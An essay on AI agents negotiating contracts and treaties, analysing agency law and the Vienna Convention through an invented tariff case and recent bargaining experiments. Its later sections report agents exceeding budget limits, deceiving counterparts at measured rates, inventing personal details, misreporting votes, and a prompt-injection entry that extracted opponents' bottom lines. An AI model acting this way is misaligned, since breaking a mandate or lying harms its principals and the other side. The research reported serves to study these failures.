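# AI systems as negotiators and treaty partners: representation, accountability and human oversight

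## What it means to negotiate as an instrument, a representative or a party

In a negotiation, sides with different interests work out terms that each will accept. States negotiate treaties and companies negotiate contracts. Until recently, both relied on people such as diplomats, trade officials, lawyers and buyers to negotiate, and used software for calculations and sending messages. AI systems can now propose terms, argue for them, draft the text and send the message that accepts an offer, with little human involvement.

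Lawyers and governments have to decide what an AI system is when it negotiates. It might be an instrument the negotiator uses, like a telephone; a representative, like an ambassador; or a party with its own obligations under the deal. The choice matters most when something goes wrong, because it helps determine who is bound by the terms and who pays for any losses.

### What an AI agent is

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to pursue a goal through many steps without instruction at each one. The model is usually a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to generate more text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert survey of the field, describes agents as systems that use tools such as memory, a computer interface and a web browser to work towards goals, which users often set in ordinary language.

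In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Kolt (2025) distinguishes AI agents from chatbots by how much control the user keeps. A person chooses a chatbot, gives it a narrow task and decides what to do with the answer, so the chatbot is a tool. An AI agent is closer to an actor, since it can plan and carry out a complex task by itself. It breaks the task into smaller ones, stores records outside the model to look up later, and uses other software to search, calculate or pay.

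In a negotiation, these parts form a loop. The model reads the other side's latest message, compares it with its instructions, drafts a counter-offer and calls an email program to send it. When a reply arrives, the loop starts again. Whether a person sees each message before it goes out depends on how the system is set up. Accepting an offer is technically just another message, so any AI agent that can send email can send it.

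A message from an AI agent does not necessarily have legal force. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that a system can meet the technical definition of an AI agent without being a legal person or having legal authority to act for anyone.

### Two meanings of "agent"

The word "agent" causes trouble here because it means different things in computer science and law. In computer science, an agent is roughly anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them, and a rational agent picks the action it expects to score best on some measure of performance. In law, an agent is a person in a particular relationship with another person, the principal. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), the American Law Institute's summary of the American rules, that relationship arises when the principal shows assent that the agent shall act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's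 control, and the agent consents.

Desai and Riedl (2025), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, compare the two meanings of "agent" and conclude that it is a mistake to equate them. Software cannot consent, so no legal agency relationship forms. The usual sanctions don't work either, because a human agent who exceeds their authority may become liable for the deal, lose pay or owe punitive damages, while a program faces none of these consequences. However, a program is much less able than an employee to disobey when the principal demands information from it.

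The *Restatement* classes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". Kolt reports this as the apparent consensus, but notes that the drafters wrote "at present", which leaves room for a different rule as the technology changes. Some scholars already want one. Matthew Scherer, whom Kolt quotes, argues that agency law has always allowed for agents who use discretion, and even for agents who act directly against their instructions. Simon Chesterman replies that the analogy fails in the hardest cases, where an AI system acts beyond anyone's control, because agency law presumes that the agent carries some responsibility of its own. Chesterman's point seems more serious for negotiation, since rules are needed most when a negotiator oversteps. Kolt also raises a middle position, that the case for applying agency law grows with the system's autonomy.

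One can borrow from agency law without accepting that software is legally an agent. Desai and Riedl use it to specify harms to avoid, and Kolt uses it to spot problems.

### Three questions

The word "representative" avoids the ambiguity. Three questions distinguish a representative from an instrument and a party: who decides the terms, whom the agreement binds, and whom the other side can sue if it is not carried out.

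| Role | Who decides the terms? | Whom does the agreement bind? | Whom can the other side sue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrument | The user | The user | The user |
| Representative | The representative, within the mandate | The principal | As a rule, the principal |
| Party | The party, often through others | The party | The party |

An instrument is a tool whose outputs count as the acts of the negotiator who uses it. If an official asks a language model for a draft proposal, edits it and sends it, the official has made the decision and the proposal counts as the state's own.

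A representative has authority to negotiate for someone else, or to bind them, but is not bound by the agreement. The principal gives the representative a mandate, which consists of instructions and limits, but no mandate covers everything. Desai and Riedl give the example of an assistant whose employer says only that an urgent document must reach a city 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant picks a courier that charges $150, although others charge $100 and $75. The assistant probably had authority to do this, because a reasonable person in the same position could have understood the instruction that way. A numerical limit would have left the assistant much less to interpret.

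A party is an entity that an agreement binds and that can make claims under it. Under the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), the main body of rules on how states make treaties, a party is a state that has consented to be bound by a treaty and for which the treaty is in force. A party needs legal personality, the capacity to hold rights or duties in a legal system. Intelligence is neither necessary nor sufficient. A company has no mind of its own but may be party to thousands of contracts, and an ambassador, however intelligent, is not a party to the treaties she signs for her state.

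The word "sue" applies only loosely between states. An injured state may be able to go to an international court, or may respond with countermeasures such as sanctions, but enforcement is not centralised, as Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* notes.

AI agents are hard to classify because the three questions may not all have the same answer. If an AI agent chooses a price that no person has seen, the answer to the first question is "the AI agent", as one would expect for a representative. If the *Restatement* is right that the program is an instrumentality, the answer to the other two is "the user". The AI agent is then an instrument that decides terms, and its user may have to honour a bargain that no person chose.

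This combination is coherent. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, envisages AI agents that do economic, military and intelligence work for a state without becoming legal actors with duties of their own. But the combination does mean that one cannot infer a system's legal role from its abilities.

### The stages of a treaty and of a contract

A treaty, in the Vienna Convention's sense, is a written agreement between states under international law. Work on a treaty begins inside each government, where ministers and officials settle the mandate. *Large Language Models and International Law* (Deeks and Hollis, 2025) lists drafting proposals and negotiating positions among five ways language models could change the practice of international law. An AI system used at this stage is an instrument, as long as officials decide what the government will ask for.

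In bargaining, the system's role depends on the arrangement. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) is an experiment in which people bargained over chips in a game and could use different kinds of AI help. An advisor recommended moves, a coach commented on the player's own moves, and a delegate bargained in the player's place. The player could read the delegate's reasons but could not veto or change its decision. The other players saw only the offers and the rationales, with no sign of whether an AI system had produced them. An advisor is clearly an instrument of the state that uses it, whereas a state that uses a delegate has handed over the choice of terms, and its counterpart may not know this.

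Once the negotiators agree, the participating states adopt the text, which settles its wording. All of them must consent, except at an international conference, where two thirds of those present and voting are enough unless they choose another rule. Negotiators then authenticate the text as definitive, often by initialling or signing it. An AI system could assemble the clauses and check that two language versions match. But consent to the text is an act of the state, and somebody has to give it in the state's name.

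Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers can sign a treaty by virtue of their office. Anyone else ordinarily needs full powers, the document by which a state names a person to represent it in making a treaty. Most multilateral treaties provide for what the United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* (2012) calls simple signature, which commits the state to little beyond refraining from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. A definitive signature, most common in treaties between two states, expresses the state's consent to be bound with no further step. Software can put a signature on a document, but that doesn't settle whether the law would treat it as the state's signature.

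Where a treaty calls for ratification, the state confirms its consent afterwards through a formal document, which it exchanges with the other side or deposits with whoever keeps the treaty. The interval gives the government time to seek approval at home, for example from its parliament. The *Handbook* distinguishes this approval from ratification at the international level, which requires a separate act. AI systems could summarise the treaty for legislators and draft the document. They could also help deliver it, since for treaties deposited with the UN, an emailed copy can suffice at first if the original follows, and the person who hands it over needs no full powers. The document must be signed by one of the three office-holders, or by someone acting in their position or with full powers from them. When the treaty enters into force for the state, the state becomes a party and must perform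 the treaty in good faith.

Two states can skip much of this, because the Vienna Convention allows them to express their consent by exchanging documents that together make up the treaty, or by any other means they agree on.

A contract takes fewer steps than a treaty. One side makes an offer, the other accepts, and both perform. An AI agent could act at each step, including payment if it holds its user's payment credentials. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, describes a start-up whose founder hands the early work to a team of AI agents. One might buy market data under a contract, while another negotiates a licence and signs a confidentiality agreement. If the data never arrived, the first agent might try to sue, although it would face large legal obstacles. Most contracts also lack the pause that many treaties have between agreeing on terms and being bound by them. Acceptance ordinarily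 binds both sides, and software can send it in seconds.

### The tariff case

In an invented example, the tariff case, State A and State B are negotiating over the tariff that A charges on a good of which it imports 2 billion euros' worth a year. A's negotiator is an AI agent with a written mandate not to go below 5%. Nobody has told B about the limit. Overnight, the AI agent accepts 3% by message.

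If imports stay constant, A collects 60 million euros a year from a 3% tariff, 40 million less than from a 5% tariff. A lower tariff usually attracts more trade, but imports would have to grow by two thirds, to about 3.3 billion euros, before A's revenue recovered. The 40 million is a loss to A's treasury but not necessarily to A as a whole, because importers and their customers keep some of what the treasury gives up.

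The facts are simple, but they raise a good many questions:

- Does the overnight message have any legal effect, or is it a draft that A can drop? Would it matter if A and B had agreed beforehand to conclude their deal by exchanging messages?
- Was the AI agent A's representative, or did A itself act, through an instrument? Could it conceivably be a party?
- Does a limit count against B if B had no way of knowing about it?
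- If the 3% binds A and A goes on charging 5%, is A responsible for a breach even though no official chose the lower figure?
- Would the result differ if A and B were companies and the message had accepted a price?
- What arrangement would have let a person see the 3% before B did, and stop it?
- Who should bear the 40 million euros: A's treasury, the officials who put the AI agent to work, the firm that built it, or B, which got better terms than A meant to give? Could any of the loss fall on the AI agent?

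If the last of these has no good answer, the tariff case contains an accountability gap, meaning that an AI system's act has consequences but others cannot properly call anyone to answer for it.

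## What AI systems do in negotiations and how far they can be relied on

The tariff case depends on two assumptions, that an AI agent can negotiate a deal and that it may break its mandate in the process. Experiments support both, but most involve shopping, second-hand goods, job offers or games, and hardly any resemble a negotiation between governments.

### From Cicero to general-purpose models

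The best-known early system is Cicero, which Meta presented in 2022. It played Diplomacy at a human level. In this board game, seven players command the European powers of the early twentieth century. Players talk in private before each round and then reveal their moves at the same time, and nothing forces them to keep their promises. A language model wrote Cicero's messages, and a planning program chose its moves.

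Meta built Cicero to play only the board game Diplomacy. Since then, researchers have written software that lets any large language model play the full game, including the private talks. The game is very different from real diplomacy. Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, point out that real negotiators choose from an enormous range of proposals and legal instruments, and can dissolve the institutions that enforce the rules.

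General-purpose models now bargain about as well as people in some simple settings. In *Strategic tradeoffs between humans and AI in multi-agent bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that people and several leading language models did about equally well overall in the same multiplayer games. Purpose-built statistical programs gained more than either, with aggressive proposals that other players often rejected.

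### Bargaining against business students

*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses exercises from a negotiation course at an American business school. Two negotiators exchange messages for up to six rounds, for example about a job offer, without knowing each other's preferences. Each side's surplus is what it gains from the deal compared with walking away. If a deal is worth 50 points to a recruiter who would otherwise get 20, the recruiter's surplus is 30. If the candidate's surplus is 50, the total surplus, or "pie", is 80 and the recruiter's share is 37.5%. The researchers can therefore measure how much value a pair creates separately from how the two sides divide it.

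In one exercise with several issues to trade off, 23 pairs of students achieved on average 87% of the maximum combined value for both sides. Two copies of OpenAI's GPT-5 bargaining with each other achieved 96%. Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 achieved 80%, which rose to 90% when the researchers added modules that track the other side's likely preferences and plan each round. With those modules, none of the 13 models did significantly worse than the students. GPT-5 also matched or beat students when it bargained against them directly, over the price of a property and over a job.

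These students had training but little at stake beyond course credit, feedback and a lottery. The exercises also come with a scoring rule that sets exactly what each term is worth to each side. No ministry has such a rule for a treaty, where the value of a clause may depend on events ten years later.

### A competition between agents

Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues invited people to write instructions for negotiating agents, then had every agent bargain with every other over purchases, leases and jobs (*Advancing AI Negotiations*, 2025). The final study covers more than 180,000 negotiations, with entrants from over 40 countries, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026).

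Agents whose instructions stressed friendliness and empathy did better overall. One entrant told an agent to use ruthless tactics and care only about winning, but it did badly because other agents walked away. Before each negotiation, the overall winner reasoned at length about its objectives, the importance of each issue and when it should walk away.

Warm agents did better mainly because they closed more deals. In the first version of the study, Vaccaro and colleagues found that warm agents claimed less value than others in the deals they reached, while dominant agents claimed more. A state should therefore be careful with this result. An agent that rarely leaves without a deal is useful if most deals are better than no deal, but in the tariff case A would have preferred no deal to 3%.

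All the agents in that version ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model, and the study covered only single encounters. States bargain with the same counterparts for decades, so reputation should matter more to them.

### Trading for real people

*Project Deal* (2026), the AI company Anthropic's own account, describes how the company had its Claude models trade on behalf of 69 employees in December 2025. Claude interviewed each volunteer for less than ten minutes about what they would buy and sell, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to behave. Each had a $100 budget. The agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals in the company's messaging system without asking anyone for approval.

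The agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees met afterwards to hand over the goods. Participants were broadly satisfied, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. One agent bought its user a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. The user had not thought to forbid this and could not step in.

Users who asked their agents to bargain aggressively did not get significantly better prices, once Anthropic adjusted for the higher asking prices they had set. Instructions did decide who won the MIT competition, but every agent there ran on the same model, so little else could separate them, and entrants had several days to refine their instructions.

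The experiment shows that agents can complete real transactions unsupervised for colleagues who trust each other and have little to lose. It provides much less evidence about how agents deal with hostile counterparts. Anthropic notes that the volunteers selected themselves and that the market was not especially competitive. The company also says the set-up does not reflect how it thinks people should deploy agents.

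### Deals that look good and deliver little

*TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026) comes closest to the tariff case. Six invented countries trade for five simulated years, and once a year their agents can bargain over tariffs and market shares. Software turns each signed deal into exact terms, rejects impossible ones and works out how much each exporter can deliver. An index scores each country on growth, inflation, unemployment, trade balance and whether it met its trade targets.

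| Type of agent | Proposals accepted | Final index |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 15% | 38.4 |
| Fixed rules | 35% | 46.9 |
| Language model that reasons step by step | 75% | 57.1 |
| The same, with a memory of the current game | 80% | 60.2 |
| Agent designed by Kong and colleagues | 85% | 68.8 |

Kong and colleagues conclude that the rate of agreement is a poor guide to the value of the agreements. Their figures support a slightly weaker claim, since the agreement rate and the index rank the five agents in the same order. But the agreement rate does not show how large the differences between agents are. Replacing fixed rules with a language model adds 40 points of agreement and about 10 points on the index. Going from that model to the researchers' own agent adds only 10 points of agreement but almost 12 on the index.

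The deals failed in two ways. Some used broad language about market access that the software could not turn into terms. Others had valid terms but did little for the country, for example because the exporter lacked capacity. The researchers' own agent did better partly because it kept a record of how earlier deals had turned out. Over 20 successive games its index rose from 58.2 to 73.2.

The countries in the test are synthetic, every language model agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, and the same team designed both the test and the winning agent. Kong and colleagues say they are not modelling real diplomacy. Before signing a proposal, their agent checks only whether the terms are possible and fit its current plan, so it could still accept a bad deal, such as the 3% tariff in the tariff case, if it passed both checks.

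A negotiator must also be predictable enough for the other side to plan around. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, studied this with four small open models in ten-round games. In each round, both agents chose between two moves, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Some pairs first exchanged non-binding one-sentence messages, which economists call cheap talk.

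Agents changed their move from one round to the next 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them. An agent that picks one of two moves with a fixed probability *p* each round would switch at a rate of 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 50%, so the higher figure suggests systematic alternation. Most of it came from two models, which switched more than 90% of the time without messages. In the other two, messages cut switching by only 14.5 and 8.3 percentage points.

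This is encouraging for anyone who wants agents to talk before they act, but a steady agent is not necessarily an honest one. Lorè and colleagues measured whether an agent repeated its last move, so an agent that consistently betrayed its partner would score as well as one that consistently cooperated. In practice, the agents that exchanged messages did cooperate more. Larger models may not have the habit of switching moves to begin with.

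### Drafting the text

Deeks and Hollis tested treaty drafting by asking ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot for a treaty to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, to be signed by the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. Both produced creditable drafts. ChatGPT's included definitions, annual reports and inspections by independent experts. The systems took about fifteen seconds to write a first draft, which would have taken the two lawyers at least several days. When asked how an American diplomat might persuade China to join, ChatGPT gave eight credible arguments.

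ChatGPT did worse when Deeks and Hollis asked it for sources. It had described how ten states of the global South view a state's responsibility for armed groups and other non-state actors under its control, but its only citation was a report on LGBT equality in Africa. It also told them that Australia had objected to Peru's claim to a 200-nautical-mile territorial sea, then said when questioned that it had no evidence of this.

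Deeks and Hollis caught these errors because they know the field. They expect language models to be especially useful to diplomats who know little about a counterpart's legal and political system, but those diplomats are also the least likely to notice a false citation. The favourable assessment of the drafts comes from the two lawyers themselves, and no delegation has negotiated over the drafts.

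Ricaud and Galushko (2026), in *Can AI agents make law?*, set models a harder task, with no existing body of treaties to imitate. The models had to write a constitution for an imagined community of AI agents. In each of 40 sessions, a single model played six or seven characters who proposed clauses, debated them and voted. The 627 resulting clauses mostly adapt familiar human law to new circumstances. Some are inventive, but many are incomplete. Only 18 of the 86 clauses on shutting down an agent specify who may decide to do it. Ricaud and Galushko conclude that the method can assist human lawmakers but cannot replace them.

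Their findings about the debate may matter more to negotiators than the clauses do. Half of the sessions included a character called the Hegemon, meant to oppose the others. In two of the six model families, it voted for every provision. A foreign ministry that rehearses with a model playing the other side might practise against an opponent much more compliant than the real one. The supposedly neutral secretary also misreported some votes.

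### What diplomats are known to use

Companies are more open than governments about their AI negotiators. MIT Sloan reports that Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone use AI agents to negotiate supplier deals. Walmart began in 2022 with contract renegotiations that its human negotiators could not have handled one by one.

Governments disclose much less. Pozniak and Sania write that many early uses of AI in foreign policy appear administrative, but that officials are increasingly exploring language models for analysis, planning and decision support. States have strategic reasons to hide which tasks they give to AI systems, and their suppliers have commercial reasons to do the same. Some uses would leave no public trace anyway, such as when an official uses an ordinary chatbot to summarise a counterpart's past statements, rehearse an argument, tidy a clause or get a rough translation.

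Published research on such uses is scarce too. Pozniak and Sania screened 79,954 records published between 2018 and April 2026 and found 12 papers that evaluate AI systems on the conduct of foreign policy. Seven of the 12 use stand-ins such as the strategy games Diplomacy and Civilization. The other five deal with military decision support, wargames, escalation, territorial disputes and responses to international events, rather than treaty bargaining. The true number is probably higher, because the screen relied on titles and abstracts and governments may hold classified evaluations. Still, a foreign minister deciding whether to trust a given system with a trade negotiation would find almost no public evidence.

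There is no publicly documented case of an AI system settling terms between states unaided. Secrecy only partly weakens this evidence. A government could easily hide that a model had suggested a tariff rate which a minister then approved, but it would struggle to hide a deal that no official had approved, because both governments would have to carry it out and the first dispute would probably expose it. The tariff case remains hypothetical, though each of its elements has appeared in at least one of the experiments.

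### Failures that matter for accountability

The clearest of these failures is an agent that ignores its price limit. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), a study of agents that buy and sell consumer goods for their users, gave some buyers a budget below what the product had cost the seller, so the right response was to walk away. Some agents made a deal anyway, with the buyer over budget or the seller at a loss. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, an article on the same research, gives the example of a buyer who wanted to spend $500 on an iPhone that usually sells for $1,000. The agent haggled the price down to $900 and bought it.

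This resembles the tariff case on a smaller scale. The agent did get the price down from $1,000 to $900, but it seems to have treated the discount as success and the budget as a preference. It is hard to say how often a current model would do this. Zhu and colleagues' scores cover only models that reliably walked away when no deal could benefit both sides, because they dropped the rest. A reviewer would also find it harder to spot breaches of vaguer instructions, such as one to protect a sensitive industry.

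AI negotiators may also deceive when their principals never asked them to. When Zhu and colleagues had transcripts judged for deception, the lie rate was about 40% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, 34% for GPT-5.2 and 32% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, while models from xAI mostly stayed around or below 10%. These rates depend on a judge's reading of each transcript, and bluffing is common among human negotiators too. The differences between models are more useful than the rates themselves, because they mean that a government's choice of supplier may affect how truthful its negotiator is, even if the instructions stay the same.

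Some false statements that AI agents make serve no purpose. In Project Deal, one agent apologised for a slow reply by saying it had been busy moving house. Anthropic suspects the model was playing the part of a person online. The remark was harmless in a chat about borrowing a dog for a day. In trade talks, a made-up detail about a state's stocks or intentions could mislead the other side, which would reasonably take it as the state's own statement.

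The other side can also manipulate the agent. One entry in the MIT competition used prompt injection, which hides instructions to an AI system in an apparently ordinary message. It got opposing agents to reveal private information, including their bottom lines. In the first version of the study, it claimed more value than any other agent, although the agents it bargained with rated the experience among the worst in the competition. The agents ran on a small model, so the result does not show how well the technique would work against a stronger one. Human negotiators can also let secrets slip, but they would be unlikely to reveal their bottom line because the other side instructed them to.

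If B had done this to A's agent, B would have known about the 5% limit when it took the 3%, and could hardly claim to have relied in good faith on the agent's authority. A could prove it only if someone had kept the messages.

Finally, one side may have the better model. Anthropic ran its marketplace four times with the same people, and in two of the runs it randomly gave participants either Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, an Opus agent got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, an advantage of roughly 12 or 13% on an average price of about $20. Stanford HAI reports a smaller gap in simulated retail sales, where buyers with weaker agents paid around 2% more than they would have if the agents had been evenly matched.

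The people with the weaker model did not seem to notice their disadvantage. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated their deals at 4.06 on average, against 4.05 for those with the stronger model. Of 28 people who had each model once in the mixed runs, 17 preferred the stronger model's result and 11 the weaker model's, a split that could easily be chance. The sums and the sample were small, so a finance ministry with its own economists might well do better at spotting a poor deal.

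When an agent breaks its mandate, A can find the breach by comparing the 3% with the 5% in its instructions. A weaker agent can lose money while obeying every instruction. No experiment has shown that a 2% disadvantage in retail sales would carry over to a contract worth 2 billion euros a year. If it did, it would cost A 40 million euros a year, as much as the breach in the tariff case. A would have no broken rule to point to and might not know it had lost anything.

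## Whether an AI system can represent a state

A state can act only through people. Under the Vienna Convention, an act in making a treaty therefore has legal effect only if someone with authority performed it or the state confirmed it afterwards. In the tariff case, the AI agent's breach of its mandate matters only if B can show that someone bound A.

### Who can act for a state

Article 2 of the United Nations convention defines full powers as a document designating "a person or persons" to represent a state. Under Article 7, a person who produces full powers counts as the state's representative for adopting or authenticating a text or consenting to be bound. A person without them also counts if the practice of the states concerned, or other circumstances, show that those states meant to do without the document. Such a practice might exist between two trade ministries that have closed deals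 for years on the word of their chief negotiators.

Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers do not need to produce full powers to conclude a treaty. An ambassador is exempt by office only when adopting a text with the host state, and a delegate only when adopting one at the conference or international organisation in question. Trade ministers have no exemption by office, so in the tariff case even the minister who wrote the mandate might need full powers to commit A.

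Under Article 8, an act by a person without authority to represent a state has no legal effect unless the state later confirms it. The International Law Commission, the UN body of lawyers that drafted the Convention, gave an example in its 1966 commentary. In 1951 a delegate signed a convention on the names of cheeses for both Norway and Sweden, although he apparently had authority only from Norway. Later ratification cured the defect. The Commission added that a state can also confirm an act by implication, if it invokes the treaty or otherwise treats the act as effective.

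### Whether "person" excludes an AI system

The argument that an AI system cannot represent a state begins with the word "person" in Articles 2 and 7. The drafters surely did not have software in mind in the 1960s, but that is weak evidence, since old words often cover new inventions. Articles 50 and 51 are stronger evidence because they assume a representative with interests of their own, whom others can bribe or frighten. Article 50 lets a state invalidate its consent to a treaty if another negotiating state corrupted its representative, and Article 51 deprives consent of legal effect if someone obtained it by acts or threats against the representative.

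American agency law poses a similar obstacle, because the definition quoted in *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) also refers to one "person" acting for another.

Lawyers use "person" for companies as well as human beings. But a company is a person because a legal system has made it one, and A has not given its AI agent that status.

The argument from the word "person" seems sound, but it shows only that the AI agent is not A's representative. It does not settle whether the agent's message can bind A. Koropatva and Vasylyshyna (2025), in *Issue of Using Artificial Intelligence in the Conclusion of Treaties*, treat AI as a tool of the state with no international legal personality. When a foreign minister accepted an offer by telegram, any question about full powers concerned the minister, not the telegraph. If AI is likewise a tool, the human who issues or adopts an AI agent's message is the representative,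 and Article 7 applies to that human.

This reply works well if a minister reads the 3% figure and sends it, but it is harder to apply when no person has seen the figure. On a narrow view, a person must adopt the particular text, while on a broad view, a minister who lets a system conclude a deal adopts in advance whatever the system accepts.

The broad view has some support. A minister who signs a treaty without reading it still binds the state, because Article 7 concerns authority, not knowledge of the terms. States may also consent by any means they agree on, so two states could agree that matching messages from their AI systems will conclude a treaty. The people who made that agreement would then have given the consent.

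However, a minister who was asleep when the AI agent chose a 3% tariff over a 5% one has arguably consented to the procedure but not to the tariff. Article 7 also has no rule allowing a representative to delegate the role to another person, let alone to a program.

The broad view seems right if a foreign minister has told the other state that it may rely on the system, because that state is relying on a human's assurance. Without that assurance, the narrow view is safer. The Convention's text does not settle the matter, and lawyers have struggled with Article 7 even when the negotiators are human. Hutchinson (1996), in *Article 7 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, was surprised that some very basic questions about the article remained unanswered.

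### An unsigned message

A's position would be strongest if the overnight message came from an address at its trade ministry with no name under it, and A and B had arranged nothing beforehand. A would argue that no person with authority had accepted anything, so it could drop the 3% under Article 8.

The lack of a signature would not by itself prevent a text from being a treaty. In the *Aegean Sea Continental Shelf* case (1978), the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, considered a communiqué that the prime ministers of Greece and Turkey had issued to the press without signing or initialling it. The Court knew of no rule that prevented such a document from being a treaty. It decided that this one did not commit the two states to bring their dispute to the Court, but it based that decision on the wording and context.

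A also could not escape by calling the exchange a mere record of talks. Bahrain made this argument in *Qatar v. Bahrain* (1994). Saudi Arabia was mediating a dispute between the two states over islands, shoals and their sea boundary. At a summit in Doha in December 1990, the foreign ministers of all three states signed minutes of their discussions, which reaffirmed earlier commitments and gave the Saudi king until May 1991 to find a solution. After that, the parties could take the matter to the Court, and Qatar did so in July 1991.

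Bahrain replied that the minutes were not a treaty. Its foreign minister stated that he had never meant to conclude a binding agreement, and that Bahrain's constitution did not allow him to conclude a treaty on territory without legislation. The Court held that the minutes listed commitments the governments had accepted, rather than only summarising a discussion, and so created rights and duties in international law. Having signed such a text, the minister could not later say that he had intended only a political understanding.

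The judgment weakens the position of a government that treats its AI agent's messages as informal. If the text contains definite commitments, such as "A will charge 3% from 1 January", a court will look at those commitments rather than at the label or what someone privately intended.

However, *Qatar v. Bahrain* was about the form of an agreement, not who may make one. Foreign ministers can bind their states by virtue of their office. If their interpreters had initialled the same minutes without authority, Article 8 would have applied. The case therefore helps B only if B can point to a person with authority who approved A's message.

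### A message under a minister's authority

Suppose that A's foreign minister had written to B a week earlier, saying that A's system would conduct the talks and that an exchange of messages would conclude the agreement. Article 13 of the Convention permits this. On the broad view, the minister represented A, the system delivered the acceptance, and the 3% binds A.

B's position is weaker if the letter came from the trade minister. B would then need to see full powers, or show that the two states had habitually relied on that minister's word in their dealings. B's position is weaker still if the letter said only that the system would "conduct the talks", because authority to negotiate does not include authority to consent. A careful government would keep the two separate. If the letter had made the deal subject to ratification, A could decline to ratify.

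### A later confirmation

Even if the AI agent's message had no effect overnight, A could give it effect in the morning. An express confirmation from the foreign minister would be enough. A's conduct would probably be enough too, for example if A relied on the deal to demand something B had promised in return.

Automation could make it unclear whether the second route applies. Suppose A's customs software reads the new rate from the negotiating system and starts charging 3% at midnight. B might argue that A had confirmed the deal by carrying it out. A would answer that one program had merely copied a number from another, and that no official had yet decided anything. A's answer seems right for the first few hours, but it gets weaker each day that officials know about the lower rate and leave it in place. A government that wants to preserve its right to disown a message should therefore not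 connect its negotiating system to any system that carries out the deal, and should promptly tell the other side that it does not accept the terms.

### Why it matters that nobody told B

Article 47 covers a representative who has authority but exceeds a specific limit on it. The state can escape the treaty on that ground only if it told the other negotiating states about the limit before the representative consented. Nobody told B about the 5% limit, so A has to honour the 3% if a person with authority was responsible for the message.

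A would gain nothing by arguing that Article 47 does not apply on the ground that it concerns limits on a representative and the 5% was a limit on a program. If the foreign minister was the representative, the 5% was an instruction to a tool that the minister used badly, and it did not limit the minister's authority.

A has a much stronger case if it argues that nobody with authority consented. Article 8 does not require A to have warned B of anything, so B can lose the deal even though it acted in good faith. Whether A's treasury keeps losing 40 million euros a year therefore depends on the seemingly technical question of whether the AI agent's message counts as a minister's act or nobody's. The secret limit does not help A if the message is a minister's act, and A does not need the limit if it is nobody's.

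Klabbers (2025), in *Disagreement Reduced to Writing*, remarks that human representatives often have unclear or contradictory instructions, or none at all. This helps explain why the other side should not have to investigate their instructions. An AI agent's written mandate makes the limits on its authority easier to prove, but having one does not mean the other side was notified of those limits.

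A could have notified B of the limit, but B would then have had little reason to accept 6%, knowing that A's agent could go down to 5%. A would have done better to say that the system had no authority to conclude anything and that A would consent only by a named minister's signature. A could have said this without revealing which tariffs it would accept.

B could ask for proof of authority. It can inspect a human negotiator's full powers, but an AI agent has no established equivalent. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, no digital identity framework in force yet extends to AI agents, and none lets a counterparty check an AI agent's conduct against its principal's authority. The technology for portable proofs already exists for people, for instance in mobile driving licences. Until something similar exists for AI agents, a letter from a foreign minister is the best evidence B can get.

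### When A's own law forbids the deal

State A might also argue that its constitution requires parliament to approve tariff changes, or reserves treaty-making to human officials. This argument would be hard to win, because Article 46 lets a state rely on a breach of its internal law about competence to conclude treaties only if the breach was manifest and the rule was of fundamental importance. A breach is manifest if it would be objectively evident to any state acting in good faith and in line with normal practice.

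The International Court applied this strictly in *Cameroon v. Nigeria* (2002). Nigeria's head of state had signed a declaration on the maritime boundary in 1975, and Nigeria later argued that its constitution required the Supreme Military Council's approval. The Court accepted that such rules are fundamental, but held that a limit on a head of state's authority is not manifest unless the state has at least properly publicised it. It also held that states have no general duty to follow each other's constitutional developments.

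By this standard, an obscure rule about parliamentary approval would not release A from the treaty. A would have a better chance with a rule that only people may conclude treaties, since practically every state follows it and B would have noticed that no person had accepted. In most such cases, though, Article 8 would already release A. Hutchinson lists the relationship between Articles 7 and 46 among the unanswered questions.

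### Error, fraud and corruption

Articles 48 to 50 offer further ways out of a treaty that someone with authority did conclude.

Article 48 covers error about a fact or situation that the state assumed to exist and that formed an essential basis of its consent. This does not include a bad bargain or an AI agent's failure to follow an instruction. A would have a better argument if the AI agent had accepted 3% because it misread B's export figures, leading A to believe it was giving up far less revenue. Even then, a state cannot plead an error if it contributed to the error by its own conduct, or if the circumstances should have alerted it. B would argue that A contributed by choosing the system and letting it run overnight, and a court would probably agree, because language models are well known to make factual mistakes.

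Article 49 covers fraud by another negotiating state. The International Law Commission described this as including false statements and other deceitful proceedings that induce a state to give consent it would not otherwise have given. Prompt injection seems to fit. If B made A's AI agent abandon its limit by hiding an instruction in a message, B deceived A through A's software, and A could invoke the fraud whether or not the agent was its representative. The case is harder if B merely extracted the 5% limit and then bargained down to it, because tricking a rival into revealing its limit does not necessarily cause the rival to consent.

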